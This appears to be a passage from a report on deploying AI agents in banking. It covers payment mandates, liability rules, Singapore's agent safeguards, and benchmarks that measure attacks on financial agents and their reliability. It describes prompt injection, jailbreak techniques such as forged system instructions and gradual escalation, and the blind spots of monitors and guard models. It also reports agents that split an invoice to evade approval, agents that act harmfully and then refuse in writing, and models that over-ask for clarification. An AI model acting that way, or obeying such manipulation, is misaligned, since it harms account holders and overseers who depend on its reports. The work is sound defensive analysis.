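The overlap could greatly reduce the share of mistakes the monitor catches. An agent that processes 500,000 invoices a year with 99.9% accuracy makes 500 mistakes. A monitor that caught 89% of them would miss 55, but one that can't detect half of them would miss at least 250, however well it scores on mistakes in general. The bank should test the monitor on mistakes its own agent has made, including the one involving the two suppliers with similar names.

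Giving the monitor different information also reduces the overlap. The monitor could see only the payment request and the bank's own records, like the separate releasing agent, but it could not then detect that the agent had misread the invoice. The bank might add a second monitor that reads the invoice, and hold the payment if either monitor flags it.

The FSB says that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. Someone therefore has to check the monitor. The clerk who reads the random 5% sample is more likely to find a blind spot than someone who reviews the alerts, because a blind spot produces no alerts. This holds only if the sample includes payments the monitor has passed and the clerk reads each invoice before seeing the monitor's result.

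## Agents that customers send to their banks

The invented bank chose its invoice agent, set the agent's limits and can suspend it at any time. It has no such control over a customer's agent. When a customer asks a technology company's shopping agent to buy something with money from her account, the bank receives only a payment request. It has never tested the agent and cannot read its instructions or logs. Refusing every such request would protect the bank but stop customers from spending their own money as they wish.

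### Four questions and a shared password

To decide on an agent's request, the bank needs to know which software the agent is, which company runs it, which customer it acts for, what that customer has allowed it to do, and whether the request falls within that authority. Confirming one of these doesn't confirm the others. For example, a well-known company's agent may act for a real customer but have permission only to read her balance, or it may have permission to buy shoes but ask to pay for a watch.

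Some customers give the agent their banking password. The bank then sees a successful login that could come from the customer, her agent or a thief, and it may not learn that an agent is involved. Even if it does, the password doesn't show that the account's owner sent the agent. The password also lets the agent do everything the customer can, from reading statements to adding payees, even if she wanted it to pay only one bill. The bank has no record of that limit, so it can't check the agent's instructions against it. If the bank texts her a one-time code as a second check, she may let the agent read her messages too, and the code then no longer shows that she is the one logging in.

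On 19 November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, managing director of MAS, Singapore's central bank, warned consumers against sharing their login details with agents. He said there were too few safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and follow their users' instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. Two days earlier, his predecessor Ravi Menon had compared an agent's authority to a power of attorney, as The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) reports. Unlike a password, a power of attorney names who may act and can limit what they may do.

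### One purchase under a payment protocol

Several technology and payment companies are developing protocols, or shared technical rules, that would replace the password with a narrower permission. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. In April 2026, Google added support for purchases made while the customer is absent and donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026). The alliance is using AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard as starting points for standards it has not yet finished (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

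In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed document that states what the agent may do. The signer's software computes the signature from the document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, while a closed mandate covers one particular purchase. Each kind includes a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money.

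AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. Suppose she has a debit card from the invented bank, which also supplies the payment credentials. Under the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go as follows.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One describes the shoes, and the other permits a payment of less than 100 dollars from her card.
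2. The customer reads the terms on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code because a language model might misstate them. She approves with her fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates with her key. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, which ties their use to that agent. She then leaves.
3. The price falls to 89 dollars. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout listing the goods and the price.
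4. The agent prepares closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a code calculated from the merchant's checkout, which would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the bank. The bank's software checks the signatures, confirms that 89 dollars is within the limit and returns a payment token for this purchase.
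6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks that the cart meets the customer's terms. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The bank approves or declines the charge, as it would for any card payment. If the payment succeeds, the merchant and its processor issue signed receipts.

If the merchant or the bank cannot confirm that the purchase meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the actual cart. AP2 shares the checkout mandate only with the merchant, so the bank does not see the description of the shoes. Although this protects the customer's privacy, it means the bank can check the amount but not whether the agent chose the right goods.

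The bank may see even less if a separate wallet company supplies the credentials. That company then checks the 100-dollar limit, and the bank receives a card charge through the payment network. The network may pass on the mandate or a flag showing that an agent took part. But *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes that AP2 does not define or change how networks and card issuers process payments. The bank may therefore have to approve or decline the charge without either the mandate or the flag.

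### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. Comparing the two payment mandates shows whether the purchase is within the stated limits. If the agent tried to pay 129 dollars for the shoes, the bank's software would refuse the payment, just as the payment tool enforces the invoice agent's limits.

The signature does not prove that the agent identified the goods correctly. A merchant might falsely describe an old model as the new version of the shoes the customer wanted. The agent could accept the description and buy the old model for 89 dollars, and every signature would be valid. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows that a purchase can pass every signature check and still not match the user's request. The paper also reports that AP2's own security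 document calls it infeasible to prevent prompt injection.

An International Monetary Fund note divides an agent payment into forming the intent, authorising the payment and settling it. AP2's signatures protect the authorisation, but a false product description misleads the agent earlier, while it is deciding what to buy.

The limits also cover only the terms written into them. If the open mandate gives a price but no shoe size, the agent can buy the wrong size without violating the mandate. And the customer may approve the terms without reading them, as people often do with permission requests.

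AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandate with its own key instead of the customer's. The signature then shows that the company vouches for the customer's consent, and the bank has to decide whether to believe the company.

A customer who agreed to one purchase could be charged for several. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. But this rule works only if the agent follows it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The bank should therefore keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted and refuse a second payment under the same permission.

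Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 142 papers, protocol documents and other works on the security of agents that buy, pay and trade. They divided these systems into layers, such as the model, its tools and the settlement of payments. They checked each pair of layers and found 12 ways that a failure in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's defences. For instance, misleading text can lead the model to place an order that looks proper, which the payment system then carries out.

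The survey also identifies weaknesses in how agents establish trust in each other and in how protocols confirm that a customer authorised a transaction. It is more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how often they occur. Mao and colleagues call three of the routes more speculative because few works support them directly. The survey concentrates on blockchain and software-interface payments, and it assesses the protocols as they stood in early 2026, before AP2 supported purchases when the customer was absent.

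### Who pays for a mistake in the United States

AP2 does not specify who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the outcome depends on the payment networks' rules and the law.

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who use debit cards and other electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If a thief steals a consumer's card or password, she loses at most 50 dollars if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. If she tells the bank later, the cap rises to 500 dollars, and she can lose more if she fails to report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. Her carelessness does not raise these limits.

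But a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. The regulation's official interpretation gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer granted. The consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. So a customer who gives an agent her password to pay a 50-dollar phone bill would probably bear the loss if the agent paid 500 dollars to the wrong company.

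It probably wouldn't help her to object that software is not a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as an individual or an organisation. The bank could answer that she made the payment herself using software, or that she gave her password to the company that runs the agent.

Regulation E is much less clear about what happens when a thief plants an instruction that makes the agent pay him. Under the official interpretation, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud. That would cover a thief who tricks the agent into revealing the password and then logs in. A thief who only tricks the agent into sending money never has the password, and the bank could argue that the customer's own agent initiated the payment. The customer could reply that the thief initiated it through her agent. The regulation does not settle which of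 them is right.

A signed mandate strengthens the customer's position if the payment exceeds its limits, because a bank that received the 100-dollar limit knew that the agent had no authority to pay 129. That knowledge would weaken an argument by the bank that the mandate is itself an access device, which would make her liable for whatever the agent did with it. If the agent stays within the limit but buys the wrong shoes, the payment is probably authorised, and she has to seek a refund from the merchant or make a claim against the agent's provider.

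### Consent and authentication in Europe

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss, or 35 pounds in the UK, if someone used a lost or stolen card or password. She bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent in protecting her credentials, and a bank may well argue that giving a password to an agent is gross negligence.

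If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show more than a correct login, because a login record is not necessarily sufficient proof of consent. A signed mandate is not necessarily sufficient either. The customer can argue that she consented to buying shoes, not to paying a fraudster, and the bank can argue that she consented to any payment within the mandate's limits. The bank's argument is stronger if she signed the limits herself. If the agent gives the wrong account number for a bank transfer, a bank that followed that number has executed the payment correctly, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

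European rules also require strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must confirm her identity with two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate fits this requirement poorly, because the customer signs it before anyone knows the final price and perhaps before the agent has chosen a merchant.

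Subscriptions avoid the problem because the merchant triggers each payment, and the customer authenticates only when she signs up. A delegated purchase might qualify for the same treatment, but a bank could object that the buyer's agent, not the merchant, triggers the payment. If the purchase does not qualify, a bank that skips authentication generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently.

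The UK goes further for bank transfers. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into authorising a payment to another UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. However, the rules describe a fraudster who deceives the consumer. If the fraudster deceives only the consumer's agent, the bank could argue that the rules don't apply, which would leave the consumer worse off than if they had been deceived themselves.

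The technology company may have to pay. In the EU and the UK, a business that initiates payments from customers' bank accounts generally needs a licence. If such a firm is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the firm. A company whose agent only passes a card token to a merchant may fall outside these rules, and the customer would then have to rely on her contract with that company.

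### Singapore's proposals

When Chia warned consumers about their passwords, he also proposed an alternative, a "Know Your Agent" protocol that MAS will help develop. The name comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out on new clients. The protocol would give a bank the agent's identity and origin, its authority and mandate, and the identity of whoever it represents. The bank could then decide which transactions to allow and give the agent a separate, secure channel, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

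The protocol would also include information about the agent's reliability, which a signature cannot supply. Getting this information may be the hardest part, because someone would have to test the agent in a way that banks trust, and the results could become outdated as soon as the company changed the model.

Know Your Agent builds on a white paper that MAS published with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026. The white paper's framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), checks an agent's decisions before they are executed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components of SAFR. Suppose a company's agent asks its bank to move 2 million dollars between accounts. The identity component would compare the agent with a register of known agents. A repository would supply the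 applicable rules, including the company's mandate and the bank's own policies. A "disposition engine" would then reject the transfer, refer it to a person, execute it, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring. A tamper-evident log would record the decision.

Fintech News Singapore reports that a firm can either build SAFR into an agent, so that the agent produces a record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests. A bank can't rebuild its customers' agents, so the gateway is more realistic for requests from outside. SAFR is voluntary. It is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, unlike the AI guidelines that MAS issued in October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

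MAS also plans a sandbox, or controlled trial, in which agents manage companies' cash and make payments with digital money. In the cash management trial, the company will set its agent's mandate, while the bank will set the controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction. A company therefore could not widen its agent's access just by signing a broader mandate.

Chia left the question of liability open: "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" The day before, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, had said that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*. That answers the question fairly clearly for a company that uses an agent to manage its cash, but not for a consumer whose agent pays the wrong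 merchant.

Experts interviewed in *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent?* (The Straits Times) want clear rules on liability and disputes before banks widely offer payments through AI agents. Sopnendu Mohanty, a former MAS official, would also let banks assess customers and block those who aren't ready to use agents. Alvin Eng of the bank UOB sees merit in such assessments but warns that denying some customers access could be unfair. AXS, a bill-payment company, is already working with Mastercard and Visa to let consumers in Singapore pay bills through agents, but has not announced a launch date.

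## Tests in which someone tries to manipulate the agent

A bank can learn how easily an outsider could misuse its agent by attacking the agent in a copy of its systems where no real money moves. Researchers do this with invented financial firms and publish the attacks as benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that anyone can run on different models. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. The rate depends heavily on whether they look for that result in the agent's words or in the firm's records.

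### Words and records

*FinSafetyBench* (2026) measures how often an attacker can get a model to write harmful financial text. On financial crimes, attacks succeeded 35.27% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 89.45% against DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures matter to a bank whose chatbot might explain how to launder money. But they are a poor guide to what an agent would do with a payment tool, because a model that refuses to explain money laundering might still process a transfer that launders money.

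An agent's words and actions can also conflict within one task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, report that some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in writing, probably because they had requested several tool calls at once without considering each one. Anyone who read only the final message would record a successful defence. Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, call this mistake a "false-safe" grade. They illustrate it with a caller who persuades a bank's agent to read out a customer's contact details and then to make a transfer. Software that checks the tool calls and the accounts can catch harmful actions that a judge of the conversation misses.

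### How FinVault works

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 31 simulated financial workplaces based on real regulatory cases. Each has a database that the agent can change, tools with different permission levels and a log of the agent's actions. Together, the workplaces contain 107 vulnerabilities, defined as specific ways for the agent to do something forbidden: 37 breaches of regulation or internal policy, 30 fraudulent approvals, 19 ways around access checks, 13 leaks of information and 8 ways to avoid an audit.

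In one scenario, the agent reviews international transfers. It can check names against sanctions lists, compare trade documents, send the money or split a transfer into smaller ones. One vulnerability is that an attacker could get the agent to split 50,000 dollars into ten transfers of 5,000, which avoids a reporting threshold. The invented bank's agent also split an invoice to avoid approval, but here the attacker asks for the split.

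FinVault uses software to check whether an attack succeeded, based on the values in the agent's tool requests, the resulting changes in the system and the content of the conversation. For example, an attack on a lending agent succeeds if the agent approves more than the limit its own tool returned. Checking the conversation is necessary because an agent can leak a customer's data without changing any record.

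Yang and colleagues used eight attack techniques. Two are forms of prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies forged tool commands or system instructions. Four are jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules through role play, gradual escalation, encoded text or hypothetical questions. In the last two, which they adapted to finance, the attacker poses as an authority or applies emotional pressure. Specialists wrote the first attacks, language models produced variations and security experts checked the results. Applying each technique to each of 107 vulnerabilities gives 856 attacks, and the benchmark also contains 107 legitimate requests.

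### Results for ten models

The ten models ran with their basic instructions and no added safeguards.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities that at least one technique opened | Business area with the highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 85.98% | Insurance, 65.2% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.31% | Insurance, 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.03% | Securities, 52.2% |
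| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 76.64% | Insurance, 56.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.94% | Risk management, 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.14% | Risk management, 32.5% |
| Gemini Flash Preview | 23.6% | 53.27% | Compliance, 32.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.12% | Compliance, 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.56% | Compliance, 14.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.17% | Compliance, 11.5% |

The choice of model made a large difference. Forged system instructions worked 64.5% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 3.7% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Yang and colleagues think the Claude models separate the firm's instructions from the user's text more strictly. In long exchanges, the Claude models also tended to ask for clarification instead of acting, which makes them safer but may slow them down on legitimate requests. Yang and colleagues did not measure this in their comparison, because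 they used the legitimate requests only to test separate filters.

Yang and colleagues conclude that insurance work is the easiest to attack because it involves discretion and urgent exceptions, while lending follows numerical limits. Their explanation is plausible for lending. In one lending case, an attacker posing as a colleague asked the agent to approve 1.5 million yuan for an applicant who earned 15,000 yuan a month. The agent applied a cap of 15 times monthly income, or 225,000 yuan, and refused.

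But insurance had the highest rate for only three of the ten models, and the business labels are doubtful. The four scenarios listed under insurance are about supply-chain credit, the valuation of investment products, the collection of online loans and the sale of trust products. The review of insurance claims is listed under credit. The published percentages match the number of cases in this list, so the grouping probably affected the results too. An insurer can conclude little from them about its own business.

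All ten models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published FinVault results for their successors. Other tests still find serious weaknesses in newer models. Chen and colleagues tested agents built on models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found all of them substantially vulnerable, though less so in finance-related settings such as PayPal than in email and calendars.

In August 2026, Pai and Xian tested four models as customer service agents at a simulated bank, with another model playing a fraudulent caller. The agents resisted between 49.5% (gpt-oss-120b) and 64.5% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) of 107 attacks. They did worst when the caller tried to pass other people's money through an account. No agent resisted more than two of these nine attacks.

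Those scores came from agents that received the relevant bank policies automatically. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the policies among 698 documents, its score fell to 51.0%. An agent can therefore fail a fraud test because it searches documents poorly, even if it would have applied the right policy. Pai and Xian describe the results as preliminary. They ran each case once and included no honest customers. They also used a language model to judge only the conversation, so their warning about false-safe grades applies to these scores.

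### One attempt or eight

In FinVault, Claude Haiku 4.5 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 by one measure and less safe by another. Attacks succeeded in 57 of 856 attempts against Haiku (6.7%) and 63 of 856 against Sonnet (7.4%). But at least one attack technique worked on 28 of the 107 vulnerabilities when the agent ran on Haiku, compared with 22 when it ran on Sonnet.

The two measures can disagree because successes may be spread across many vulnerabilities or concentrated in a few. If every attack on Sonnet had an independent 7.4% chance of success, all eight techniques would fail on about 54% of vulnerabilities (0.926^8). At least one would succeed on the remaining 46%, or about 49 of the 107. In the actual test, at least one technique succeeded on only 22.

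The successful attacks on Sonnet were therefore clustered. The 63 successes exploited only 22 vulnerabilities, almost three each, and none of the eight techniques worked on the other 85. Whether an attack worked depended partly on what the attacker asked for, not just on the technique. The successful attacks on Haiku were less clustered, at about two for each vulnerability exploited. The same calculation for Haiku predicts that attackers would exploit about 43% of vulnerabilities, but they exploited 26.17%.

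Clustering makes the repair easier. If several techniques can get an agent to split a transfer, the bank can defend against all of them by removing the splitting tool or making the software reject split transfers. But the 85 vulnerabilities that Sonnet's attackers failed to exploit may still be exploitable, because each faced only eight attempts.

If an attacker has one chance, the attack success rate is the more useful measure. But a criminal who emails forged invoices to the invented bank can try as often as he likes and needs only one to work, so the share of vulnerabilities that at least one technique exploits matters more to the bank. Sonnet is the better choice by that measure, though a difference of six vulnerabilities out of 107 could easily be due to chance. The share also depends on how many techniques the researchers try, because adding a ninth could raise it but not lower it.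 A bank therefore can't compare the share across benchmarks that use different numbers of techniques.

### What a filter costs

Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models, which are language models that label a request as safe or unsafe. The last column below shows how many of the invented bank's 2,000 daily invoices each guard model would wrongly label unsafe, given its false positive rate, if all of them were genuine.

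| Guard model | Attacks it detected | Legitimate requests it flagged | Genuine invoices it would flag each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.10% | 29.91% | 598 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.38% | 43.93% | 879 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.07% | 12.15% | 243 |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests than of attacks, so a flag would be slight evidence that a request was legitimate. Yang and colleagues consider LLaMA Guard 4 the most practical of the three. But if each flagged invoice took five minutes to check, clerks at the hypothetical bank would spend about 50 hours a day on LLaMA Guard 4's false alarms, more than six people's work.

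Those clerks would also find very few attacks. If two of the 2,000 invoices contained an attack, LLaMA Guard 4 would on average catch 1.2 of them and flag about 598 genuine invoices, so about one flag in 490 would be correct. A clerk who sees hundreds of false alarms for every real attack will probably start to dismiss the flags.

Both LLaMA guards may have raised false alarms partly because they sorted requests into general categories of harm, such as non-violent crime, specialised advice and privacy, which ordinary financial work often touches on. GPT-OSS-Safeguard used categories written for finance and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed almost four in five attacks. Routine invoices might cause fewer false alarms than FinVault's legitimate requests, which Yang and colleagues paired with the vulnerabilities. The detection rates don't measure how much damage the guards would prevent,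 because some of the attacks they caught would have failed anyway.

### Checking each step as the agent works

A filter that reads only the request can miss an attack that becomes clear several steps later. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks an agent throughout its task. Fixed rules first score the user's request for signs such as urgency, large sums or references to approvals that don't exist. Before each tool call, more rules score the tool, the values the agent wants to send and the order of its steps. The software uses the higher of the two scores as the step's risk.

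It then adds up the scores of the last five steps. If the total is 1.0 or less, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, judges the tool call. If the total is higher, the larger GPT-4o judges it. An "unsafe" verdict blocks the call. If the verdict is "uncertain", the software adds the warning signs to the agent's input, and the agent can refuse, change its plan, ask a person or continue.

The total score mattered in one attack, where the attacker sought approval for a 20-million-yuan invoice with weak signs of a fake trade. Each of the five steps scored only 0.22, so a check on any one of them would have found little wrong. The total was 0.88 after four steps, and the fifth raised it to 1.10, which brought in the larger model. The agent then referred the invoice to a person.

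Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. Even without FinHarness, the agent approved only 44 of the 107 legitimate requests.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o judges every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
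| FinHarness, always using GPT-4o | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| Adapted GuardAgent | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Adapted InferAct | 0.9% | 8.4% |

The adapted version of InferAct, an earlier design, had the fewest successful attacks, but it allowed only 9 of the 107 legitimate requests. An agent that refused everything would have had no successful attacks. FinHarness reduced successful attacks from 41 to 16 while approving two fewer legitimate requests. It did not do significantly better than having GPT-4o judge every step, so its main benefit over that simpler arrangement is lower cost, since it used GPT-4o for only about a fifth of its judgements. A version of FinHarness that always used GPT-4o was significantly safer than the simpler arrangement, which suggests that the rules and warnings do help.

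The timing of the check mattered more than most details of the design. When GPT-4o judged each step after the tool had run, its verdict could only influence the agent's next step, and 38.3% of attacks succeeded, the same as with no judge. Only 17.8% succeeded when it judged each step before the tool ran.

Jia and colleagues also tried LlamaFirewall, an existing security tool with two scanners. The first searches for typical injection phrases and flagged none of the 311 steps it checked, because FinVault's attackers mostly tell plausible business stories. The second flagged 158 steps for human review, but no human took part in the test. When the agent treated the alerts as advice, 40.2% of attacks succeeded and it approved 50.5% of legitimate requests. They calculated that if every alert blocked the task, these figures would fall to 5.6% and 26.2%. The protection would therefore depend largely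 on how well a reviewer handled the alerts.

FinHarness made some simple attacks more likely to succeed. In a separate set of attacks, direct injection worked in 6 of 24 cases with FinHarness, compared with 2 of 24 when GPT-4o mini judged each step alone. In one successful attack, the attacker supplied a ready-written command to change an audit record and described the change as a correction. FinHarness passed the case to GPT-4o, which accepted the explanation. Jia and colleagues suggest adding ordinary code that rejects any message containing a ready-written tool command, which could have stopped this attack.

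### Attacks over several messages

An attacker who fails with one message can send another. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced CNFinBench, a broad benchmark of financial tasks that includes 321 attack conversations of four messages each. After each reply, a language model playing the attacker changes its approach based on what the target said, such as by softening the request, adding urgency or asking for technical details. Other language models score the target's replies out of 100, deducting points for each violation.

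GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 99.9 on two sets of single-message attacks, but only 44.6 when an attacker posed as a colleague or trusted user and gradually asked for more access. The two kinds of test use different scoring rules, so their scores can't be compared exactly. Still, a bank that tested GPT-5 only with single messages would have had little warning of the lower score.

Across the 22 models, the average number of violations rose by 159.05% from the first reply to the second. When the attacker posed as an insider, it rose by 280%, from 0.25 to 0.95 violations per reply, and reached 1.40 by the fourth reply. The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small, but the early jump suggests that many models resisted the first request and then complied with the next. Ding and colleagues blame excessive trust in the attacker's claimed identity, since the models tended to help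 supposed coworkers without checking their authority.

In FinVault, gradual escalation was the most effective of the eight techniques against Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a success rate of 14.0%, but one of the two least effective against Qwen3-Max, at 38.3%. A bank would have to test its own model to learn whether gradual escalation works against it.

CNFinBench's judges scored text, so a low score means that a model wrote something it shouldn't have, not that it moved money. Ding and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of three financial experts on a tenth of the subjective cases in the whole benchmark. Agreement was good, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

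### Invented firms and prepared attacks

FinVault's simulated firms sometimes give the agent more authority than a careful bank would. In the transfer scenario, the payment tool has a setting that overrides the sanctions check, and one vulnerability is that an attacker may persuade the agent to use it. If a bank removed that setting, the attack would fail however persuasive the attacker was. FinVault's attack success rates are therefore best read as the risk from a model whose tools permit the forbidden action. They may overstate the risk at a bank with strict limits, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real financial systems are larger and more complicated than the simulated ones.

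The attacks also come mainly as requests from the agent's user. At the invented bank, the bank gives the agent its task, and the more likely attacker is a stranger who hides an instruction in an invoice. A model that handles dishonest users well may handle instructions hidden in documents badly, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues found that the same agent could be considerably better at resisting one kind of attack than the other.

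The 856 attacks also provide less evidence than 856 independent attacks would. They all target the same 107 vulnerabilities, and language models wrote many of them by varying the specialists' originals. These variations may share phrasing that a human criminal would not use. Testing a thousand more would mostly show how models respond to the same ideas in different words.

FinVault's attacks are fixed and public, so developers can also design a defence around them, while a real attacker could adapt to the defence. Some of FinHarness's rules look for pretexts that appear in FinVault, such as a false claim that the system is in test mode. Jia and colleagues say the rules reflect general signs of deception, and the software never receives the type of attack or the expected answer. They also ran FinHarness without retuning on 27 financial attacks from another benchmark, where it reduced the number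 of successful attacks from 11 to 6. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and those attacks were also fixed.

FinVault counts every successful attack equally. An agent that reveals one customer's address and an agent that sends a million dollars to a sanctioned company each add one success to the total. Two models with the same attack success rate could therefore expose a bank to very different losses.

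## Tests in which nobody attacks the agent

An agent can cause harm even when every message it receives is honest. It may make an error or commit misconduct, such as splitting an invoice to avoid needing approval. Researchers test for errors by comparing the agent's result with a correct one, and for misconduct by giving the agent a reason to break a rule and checking whether it does.

### Succeeding every time

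Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. A bank also needs repeatability, the ability to complete the same task correctly each time. Researchers measure it with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass^k equals p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts.

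The attempts may not be independent. Another agent might complete the same 90% of tasks on every attempt and always fail the rest. Its accuracy would also be 90%, but so would its average pass^8. A bank would much prefer this agent, provided the bank can work out which tasks the agent fails. If they are all invoices in foreign currencies, the bank can send those to a clerk, but it can't do that with failures that occur at random.

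In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a score that measures consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, take the success rate p and calculate (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A bank would need to look at accuracy too, because an agent that always fails gets the top score. They also measure whether agents can cope with reworded requests and failing tools, and predict their own mistakes. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

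### Customer service at a simulated bank

τ-Banking, a benchmark by Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, measures both accuracy and repeatability. It contains 97 customer service tasks, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a charge, and a language model plays the customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules, and even some of its own tools, in a library of 698 documents. An average task takes between nine and ten tool calls.

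Software grades the agent by comparing the bank's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final version. In 96 of the 97 tasks, this requires no language model as a judge, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study how agents learn from feedback. The comparison also catches actions the customer didn't request. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company behind the benchmark, many models do what the customer wanted and then do something extra, such as filing a fraud dispute when she only needed a new card.

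| Results | Leading model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed four times out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The newest scores come from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third place is less than one of the benchmark's 97 tasks, so the ranking means little. Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself. It doesn't report pass^4, so its scores can show progress in accuracy but not in repeatability.

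Sierra says that pass^4 has more than doubled since the launch, comparing GPT-5.5 with the set-up that had the best accuracy in March. But GPT-5.2 with a different search method had already reached a pass^4 of 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 improves on that by only about half.

GPT-5.5 completed 20 of the 97 tasks in all four runs. If it had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about two, so its failures are not purely random. It completed about 36 tasks in an average run, so a bank that ran the test only once would see about 16 successes that the agent couldn't repeat every time.

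Shi and colleagues also gave agents exactly the documents each task required, so they didn't need to search. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still completed only 39.7% of the tasks. One difficulty was the order of actions. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a charge and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order she mentioned them, filing the dispute first. In another task, the customer claims that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. Many agents credited her account without checking her claim, although the system had shown them that a dispute was still under review.

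These tasks are designed to be difficult. Leading models complete over 80% of the tasks in the benchmark's older versions, which cover airlines, shops and telecoms.

### Financial analysis

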